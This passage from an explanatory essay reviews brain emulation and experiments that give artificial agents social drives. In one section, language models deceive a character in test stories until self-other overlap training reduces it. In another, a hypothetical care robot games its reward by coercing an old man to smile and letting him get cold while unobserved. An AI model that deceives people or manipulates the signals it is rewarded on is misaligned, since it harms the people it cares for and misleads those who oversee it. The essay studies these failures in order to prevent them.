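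Realistic movement is therefore poor evidence that a model works like the animal it resembles. The training uses rewards, but these depend on how closely the model's legs match those of real flies, which isn't something a fly wants. Brunton and colleagues believe a random network would have done as well as the worm's, but they didn't try one, and the reviewers asked them to. One reviewer also suspected that the method works best for rhythmic behaviours such as walking, since the worm's circuits produce rhythms.

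The criticism applies more to the Eon fly's walking than to its feeding. Its walking depends on trained controllers, whereas Shiu and colleagues did not train the path from taste to MN9, and shuffling the connection strengths almost always broke it. The Eon fly is best seen as a reasonable model of a few reflexes, attached to a body that moves realistically for other reasons.

Because it models only the brain, it also lacks the nerve cord circuits that control much of a fly's movement. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map of the fly's entire nervous system, published in Nature in June 2026. The map suggests that many local circuits share control of behaviour.

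### One wiring diagram, different dynamics

Even a perfect map would leave some important properties open. Suppose a group of hunger neurons excite one another, and we know every connection between them. We don't know their gain, meaning how strongly each neuron responds to a given input. If the fraction of activity they feed back to themselves is 0.9 times the gain, the formula for feedback loops in the previous section gives these results:

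| Gain | Feedback | How long activity lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.18 s |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 1 s |
| 1.1 | 0.99 | 10 s |

The wiring is the same in each row, but the animal's hunger might fade almost at once or last long enough for it to look for food.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how recordings could settle such questions. They used one artificial network, the "teacher", to stand in for a brain. A second network, the "student", had the teacher's wiring but not the properties of its individual neurons. They adjusted the student until it matched the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also matched the rest.

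The method performed well above chance with the wiring diagram and failed without it. The number of neurons it needed recordings from depended on how many independent patterns the activity contained, not on the size of the network. For example, if the activity of all the hunger neurons rises and falls together, recording one of them might be enough to work out the gain. Researchers might therefore be able to model a large brain without recording most of it.

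Copying a motive by this method would still be difficult. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar used real fly wiring for two of their teacher networks, but all the teachers were artificial networks with fairly simple rules. Real neurons also respond to hormones and peptides. Recordings reveal only the properties that affect activity during the recording, so a researcher who studied only well-fed flies might learn very little about the gain of their hunger neurons.

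Researchers can also fill in missing properties by training the model on the task the circuit performs. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a model with the fly's wiring and trained it to detect motion. The model's activity agreed with the results of 26 earlier studies, and Eon used the model for its fly's vision. The approach works because we already know those circuits detect motion. To use it for a social drive, researchers would have to know what the drive makes the animal pursue, which is what they hoped to learn from the copy.

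### How measurement limits a copy

The 2008 roadmap for brain emulation ranked models by how much biological detail they include, while a 2026 review led by Ruohan Zhang ranks them by how much of the living brain researchers can measure. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* explains that this "measurement-defined emulation scale" has three parts: how fine the measurements are, how much of the brain they cover, and how often researchers can update them. Adding simulated neurons doesn't make a copy more faithful if nobody has measured what those neurons do.

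Zhang's review discusses the digital twin, a model of one person that researchers keep correcting with new data. For a human brain, the review proposes combining detailed maps of small regions, statistics about cell types and circuits, and whole-brain scans. This could work well for predicting the course of a disease. It looks less promising for individual motives, because a whole-brain scan can't show the connections between single neurons that might distinguish Nora's feelings about Tom from her feelings about a neighbour.

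Regular updates would help correct the slow drift that might otherwise weaken a copy's attachments. If Nora's copy became a little less fond of Tom each day, new measurements of Nora could restore its fondness. But the drift would resume once the measurements stopped, so a copy used as an independent agent would need to maintain its motives without them.

### Prospects for mouse and human brains

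*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the full report, says that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could be built within the decade. It puts the cost of such a project in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The project could show which details a fly's or a small fish's drives depend on, if its researchers tested drives as well as reflexes.

Mapping a mouse brain is much harder because it has about 70 million neurons. *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Having people check the results would cost another $7–21 billion, or roughly $100–300 per neuron. Better software could greatly reduce the cost of checking, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that recent methods have cut errors about tenfold.

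The largest detailed map of mouse brain tissue so far contains about 120,000 neurons, all from the visual cortex. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* reports that artificial networks based on wiring and recordings from this region did better on decision-making tasks than networks without those constraints. Copying part of the cortex may therefore make a system more capable well before anyone can copy a mouse's drives, which is what critics of emulation research fear.

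The largest human wiring map covers about 0.00007% of a brain. Images of a whole human brain at a similar resolution would take up more than a zettabyte, or a billion terabytes. Startbase reports that Eon hopes to reproduce a mouse brain and later a human one, but the fly model doesn't show that Eon's approach would preserve the motives of a mouse or a human.

### An experiment that would count as copying a drive

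Hunger in the fruit fly is probably the best place to start, because researchers have the wiring, know roughly where hunger acts, and can test real flies quickly. A convincing experiment might go like this:

1. Build a model from the connectome and from recordings of both fed and starved flies as they taste plain sugar.
2. Give the model a body that uses up energy and gains it from food. Let its energy level affect the brain only through signals that researchers have measured in flies.
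3. Without adjusting the model further, predict what flies will do in situations that nobody used to build it. These could include how much bitterness a starving fly will accept, whether it ignores dust to reach food, and whether it learns to approach a smell that came before sugar. The model should also stop eating when it is full.
4. Repeat the predictions with shuffled wiring, and again with the hunger signals removed. Both versions should do much worse.

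Passing would mean that one internal state changed several behaviours in the right way, including a newly learned one, and that the controls showed this depended on the fly's own wiring and chemistry. A model that only extended its proboscis more readily when hungry would not pass.

A similar experiment could test a social drive once researchers have mapped and recorded enough of a mouse's brain. The mice in Dulac's laboratory sought more company after five days alone than after a shorter separation, and running through a soft cloth tunnel partly satisfied this need. A simulated mouse with a copied drive for company should show both effects without being programmed to.

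## Whether artificial agents built on these ideas behave pro-socially

Researchers have hand-written simple social drives for artificial agents, but nobody has copied a mouse's drive for company into a simulated mouse. Most of these agents act in tiny worlds that contain a partner and some food. The experiments show whether such a drive makes an agent help its partner, and how little biological detail the drive needs.

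### Seeing a need and being affected by it

*Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026), one of the newest and simplest experiments, starts from the idea that another's distress can disturb one's own bodily regulation. The agent has an energy level, and its own distress is the amount by which that level falls short of a set point. Its total distress is its own distress plus its partner's multiplied by a weight, w. The agent picks the plan with the best predicted effect on its own internal state. Sanyal kept homeostasis but left out nearly everything else, including hormones and learning.

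In the first task, the agent has one piece of food and an energy level of 0.55. Its partner has an energy level of 0.20 and can't do anything. The agent eats the food if w is below about 0.91 and passes it to its partner if w is higher. Passing the food leaves the agent with an energy level of 0.54 instead of 0.79, and the partner with 0.44 instead of 0.19. In the second task, the agent has to fetch food from one end of a corridor and carry it past a hazard to a partner at the other end. An agent with coupling did this, while an agent without coupling ate the food.

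Sanyal compared these agents with one that could read its partner's energy level but had no coupling. That agent behaved exactly like one that knew nothing about its partner. Helping also stopped when Sanyal switched off the coupling in a helpful agent or gave it the wrong energy level for its partner.

Increasing the coupling, w, didn't always produce more help. When living and moving took little energy, the agent in the corridor helped once w reached 0.25. When Sanyal raised the energy needed for both, the agent never helped, even with w at 1. So no single value of w makes an agent caring in every situation.

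The main weakness is that the result for the observing agent follows from the design. Sanyal points out that without coupling, information about the partner can't affect the agent's score. The experiment makes the mechanism easy to inspect, but it can't show that observation never leads to helping in more complicated agents.

Agents that learn provide a better test. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) used reinforcement learning to train agents on a task inspired by capuchin monkeys, which sometimes share food through a mesh. At each step, one agent, the possessor, chooses whether to eat or to pass food to its partner. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy turns low with a probability of 0.1 per step unless the agent gets food. The possessor's reward is the reduction in its drive, as in Keramati and Gutkin's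 model. The drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3 when it is low.

Suppose the possessor has high energy and its partner has low energy. With a coupling of w = 0.5, the expected drives after one step are as follows:

| Action | Possessor's own drive | Partner's drive | Possessor's total drive with coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 0.05 | 3.00 | 1.55 |
| Pass | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.37 |

Without coupling, the possessor compares 0.05 with 0.35 and eats. Information about its partner's hunger doesn't change either number. With coupling, it compares 1.55 with 0.37 and passes the food.

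The trained agents' behavior was consistent with these numbers. Over 20 training runs, agents without coupling rarely passed food, whether or not they could see their partner's energy, while those with coupling passed enough to sustain both agents. Among agents with coupling, those that couldn't see their partner's energy passed food far too often, while those that could see it passed food mainly when their partner needed it.

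Yoshida and Man found the same pattern in two larger worlds. In one, both agents could move around and gather food, but an accident could leave either one unable to move until the other fed it. Without coupling, the agents didn't learn to help, even though each might seem to have a selfish reason to keep the other alive. This is mild evidence against the idea that vulnerable agents that depend on one another will come to care without built-in coupling. Agents that trained for longer or kept track of favours might still learn to help without it.

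Christov-Moore and colleagues cite the coupling result in support of their account of care. The result supports the "obligatory link" that Man and Damasio wanted to build into robots, but not the hope that care will develop without one. They also describe an agent that gave up some of its freedom of action so that a simulated pet could move around, although it had no explicit goal of helping. But this happened when the pet's states were part of the agent's own representation, so it may just be another form of coupling.

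### Learning to read a partner

In the first version of these experiments, the simulation gave the agent its partner's exact level of hunger. For *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) gave each agent an outward expression, a list of five numbers that depends on its energy. The possessor learns to estimate its own energy from its own expression. It then uses what it has learned to estimate its partner's drive from the partner's expression, and adds that drive to its own.

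This resembles the step in Byrnes's account where Nora recognises Tom's misery with a predictor trained on her own misery. It works here because both agents produce expressions in exactly the same way. A machine whose body and expressions were unlike ours could not learn to read people this way.

The pair's survival time in a small grid world shows how well the method worked:

| Possessor | Steps survived with a trained reader | Steps survived with an untrained reader |
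|---|---|---|
| Sees the expression, no coupling | 356 | 368 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Coupling, and sees the expression | 2,625 | 1,125 |

A partner that began at its set point and never ate would last 333 steps, so agents without coupling gave it little or no help. Surprisingly, the last column shows that agents often kept their partners alive even when coupled to the output of an untrained reader, which turns expressions into more or less arbitrary numbers. Yoshida and Man can't fully explain this, and it didn't happen in the simpler food-sharing task. The result suggests that in a world with so few things to do, an agent can end up helping without an accurate idea of what its partner needs.

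### Concern that isn't returned

The partners in most of these tasks can't take advantage of an agent that cares about them, but they can in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026), where agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent weights its partner's points by c and its own by 1 − c. It also learns to predict what its partner will do.

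Prediction alone didn't produce cooperation. When c was zero, agents that learned about their partners cooperated no more than those that didn't. Agents kept cooperating when both had a high enough c, but when only one did, the other exploited it.

This follows from how the game awards points. If an agent expects its partner to cooperate, it loses 2 points by cooperating and its partner gains 3, which is worthwhile if c is above 0.4. If it expects its partner to defect, it loses only 1 point by cooperating and its partner gains 4, which is worthwhile if c is above 0.2. So if an agent considers only the next round and has a c of 0.3, it would cooperate with a partner it expects to defect and defect against one it expects to cooperate. If its c is above 0.4, it would cooperate with every partner, including those that always defect.

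Albarracin and colleagues found that agents that planned over more rounds cooperated much more with a partner that repaid them in kind. It can also help to let an agent's concern for another depend on their relationship. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe agents that give gifts to encourage cooperation and use what they have learned about their relationships to avoid exploitation. The liking parameter in Byrnes's circuit plays a similar role. Fixing that parameter at a high value to remove spite would also remove this protection against exploitation.

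### Empathy through simulated dopamine

Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences has kept more of the brain's organisation. *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms*, by Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024), starts from evidence that seeing someone in pain activates some of the same brain areas as being in pain. In their model, activity in these areas suppresses dopamine. Relieving the other person's distress lets dopamine rise again, which rewards the helper.

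The model has groups of spiking neurons for perception, mirroring, emotion and dopamine. An agent turns from green to red when in distress, and it learns to associate the colour with the feeling because the relevant neurons fire at nearly the same time. Seeing a partner turn red later activates the same emotion neurons. Zhao and colleagues left out most other details. Distress is either present or absent, and the model has only about 16,000 adjustable numbers.

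In the main task, an agent gets 10 points for reaching its own goal and loses 1 for every step. When its partner turns red, it can make a detour to a square that relieves the partner's distress. The researchers varied the agent's empathy by inhibiting some of its emotion neurons:

| Empathy level | Episodes with helping, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 10 |
| 70% | 5 to 9 |
| 45% | 3 to 6 |
| 10% | 0 |

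Agents with a moderate level of empathy helped mostly when the detour was short. Agents began helping when the empathic reward was about 47% of the total, or roughly 9 points compared with 10 for the agent's own goal.

This trade-off is weaker evidence than it looks. Zhao and colleagues amplified the empathic reward so that the agent would put others first, and the agent can still continue toward its own goal after helping. The experiment shows that an agent will take a longer route if its designers reward it enough for doing so.

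Zhao and colleagues' second task involves three agents and ten snowdrifts. Clearing a drift gives every agent 6 points, but the agent that clears it loses 4. Agents with high empathy cleared about 8.5 drifts, compared with 4.3 for an ordinary reinforcement learning method and 6.7 for agents that shared their rewards. But when the researchers removed empathy from their own model, its agents cleared only 0.3. Selfishness can't fully explain this, because even a selfish agent gains 2 points by clearing a drift that nobody else will clear. The model without empathy probably learned the task badly, so the difference between 0.3 and 8.5 doesn't measure the effect of empathy alone.

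The most useful result for safety came from tests with a partner that sometimes faked distress. Over ten trials, an agent with 95% empathy made 124 real rescues, responded to 63 false alarms, and reached its own goal in only four trials. When Zhao and colleagues made the agent check whether its partner was near anything dangerous before responding, it responded to no false alarms and reached its goal in all ten trials. They acknowledge that the deception was crude and that a cleverer partner would be harder to catch.

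### Language models that represent self and other alike

Another approach tries to change how an existing model represents people, without adding a reward for anyone's welfare. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) cites studies of people who have performed extreme acts of altruism. Their responses to their own distress and to other people's are unusually similar in the anterior insula, a region involved in empathy. People with psychopathic traits show less of this overlap when they see someone in pain.

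Carauleanu and colleagues kept only the idea of overlap. They gave a language model pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they were about the model or a character called Bob. In one pair, the model was told that it wanted to steal an object and asked which room it would suggest to itself, or asked which room it would suggest to Bob if he wanted to steal the object. The researchers then adjusted the model to make its internal activity at one layer more similar for the two prompts in each pair.

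The test was a story in which the model and Bob both want to steal the same valuable object. Bob asks where it is, and the model can deceive him by naming the wrong room. The researchers compared the trained models with the originals and with models they had simply asked to be honest:

| Model | Deceptive answers before | When asked to be honest | After overlap training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
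| Gemma, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The models' general abilities hardly changed. The two larger models also stopped deceiving Bob in a new story about a treasure hunt, but Mistral still deceived him 99.7% of the time. The result for Mistral varies between versions of the paper. A workshop abstract with the same title reports a fall from 95.2% to 15.9%. Mistral's starting rate differs by more than 20 percentage points between the two versions, so it may depend heavily on how the researchers set up the test.

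The models may have learned something much simpler than honesty. A thief choosing a room for itself will choose the one with the valuable object. If training makes the model treat a question about Bob like a question about itself, it will give Bob the same answer. The models could still say where Bob would look for an object 95% to 100% of the time, so they didn't completely confuse themselves with him. An independent replication could test this explanation with stories in which the honest answer for Bob differs from what the model would choose for itself.

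Carauleanu and colleagues also trained small agents in a game where one could lead the other into a trap. Overlap training made the deceptive agent behave much more like an honest one, although the game still rewarded deception. But the researchers trained the agent for overlap and for the game's reward at the same time, so the result doesn't show that overlap would last if they stopped encouraging it while the game still rewarded deception. Byrnes's argument against Millidge suggests that it wouldn't.

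A more basic objection is that representing someone's feelings the way you represent your own isn't the same as caring about them. If Nora loves surprise parties and Tom hates them, and she represents his feelings as if they were hers, she will throw him a party. Overlap also can't create a value that a machine lacks. A machine that treated Tom's misery exactly like its own would ignore it if its own misery didn't matter to it, and it isn't clear that a language model has anything like misery. Even if it does, the brain studies show only a correlation between overlap and altruism.

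Honesty and concern for others can also conflict. In the test story, the honest answer helps a burglar steal. A model that cared about the owner would not help the burglar, so we can't infer from a low rate of deception whether the model cares about anyone.

### When the agent can change the display

In Yoshida and Man's later experiments, the coupled agent's reward depends on its partner's expression because the agent can't observe its partner's hunger directly. A machine that looked after people would be in the same position. Suppose the care robot from the earlier example gets a reward equal to the fall in the elderly man's displayed drive. His comfort is at 6 and his set point is 10, so his drive is 16. The robot would incur a penalty of 4 for the electricity needed to warm his room, but only 1 for threatening to stop visiting unless he smiles.

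| What the robot does | His real drive afterwards | His displayed drive | Robot's reward minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warms the room | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Makes him smile | 16 | 0 | 15 |
| Nothing | 16 | 16 | 0 |

The robot makes him smile. Training it to read faces better wouldn't help, because his face no longer shows how he feels.

Suppose the designers prevent threats, but the robot still gets rewards and penalties only while it is watching him. If it stays in the room while he gets cold, it loses 16 points and regains them by warming him up, but if it leaves while he gets cold, it loses nothing and still gains 16 when it comes back to help. It therefore has a reason to let him get cold repeatedly while it isn't looking, and to stop him from learning to use the heating himself.

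The designers could make the robot remember how comfortable he was when it last saw him, and penalise it for any decline when it returns. This removes the profit, but the robot would then do better never to go back. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, it loses 16 points when it sees him and gains only 14.4 by warming him one step later.

A more promising solution is to base the reward on the robot's estimate of how he is doing, even when it isn't watching him. The robot would then lose reward as soon as it realised that his room must be getting cold, just as we stay afraid of a spider when we close our eyes. The estimate should also reflect everything the robot knows, including that it forced him to smile. But the designers would have to connect the reward to an estimate the robot had learned for itself, which is the symbol grounding problem again. They would also have to keep the reward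 from distorting the estimate.

Social drives in animals can go wrong in similar ways. A cloth tunnel partly satisfied the lonely mice in Dulac's laboratory. A dummy can quiet a hungry baby for a while without feeding it. Cuckoo chicks exploit parental care by begging so intensely that much smaller birds keep feeding them. People can look away from a suffering friend, and some parents discourage their children from becoming independent.

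Several things probably limit the damage. A baby's crying comes from its hunger, so it starts again if nobody feeds it. Animals usually have few ways to change a signal without meeting the need behind it. Parents who regularly ignored their young or kept them dependent would tend to have fewer grandchildren, so evolution would have weakened those habits. A person treated this way may get angry, and friends may disapprove. A capable machine might face none of these limits. It could find many more ways to change a signal, evolution would not have tested its drives, and it would not mind disapproval unless its designers had given it a reason to.

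### How much biology the agents needed

None of these agents contains oxytocin or a detailed model of the hypothalamus. In Sanyal's experiment, a single number represents all the body's needs, and one more number makes the agent help. This supports Byrnes's view that the source of reward matters more than the details of the learner. Zhao and colleagues used spiking neurons and named brain regions, but they didn't test whether these were necessary. They could do so by giving an ordinary reinforcement learning agent the same empathic reward. If it helped just as often, the spiking neurons and brain regions would not be needed to produce helping in these tasks.

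But the designers supplied most of what a brain would have to work out. They decided which object was the partner, which variable represented the partner's need, and how much weight the agent should give that need. They also gave the agent an action that met the need directly. Nora, by contrast, has to recognise from a text message that Tom is unhappy, and then decide whether he would prefer a visit or to be left alone. We can't learn from these experiments how much biological detail a designer would need in order to reproduce those abilities.

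The small worlds also make it hard to see how a coupled reward can fail. Sanyal's agent can move, pick up food, eat it, pass it on or do nothing, but it can't threaten its partner or alter its partner's display. An agent that always helps in this world might behave very differently with more options.

Researchers could test this with little extra work by adding a few actions to the existing tasks, such as letting the agent cover its partner's display, leave the room, or block its partner's own route to food. If agents with coupling used these actions, researchers could check whether they stopped when the reward was based on a running estimate of the partner's need. They could also include a partner that sometimes refuses food, since an agent rewarded only for increases in its partner's energy would have no incentive to accept the refusal.
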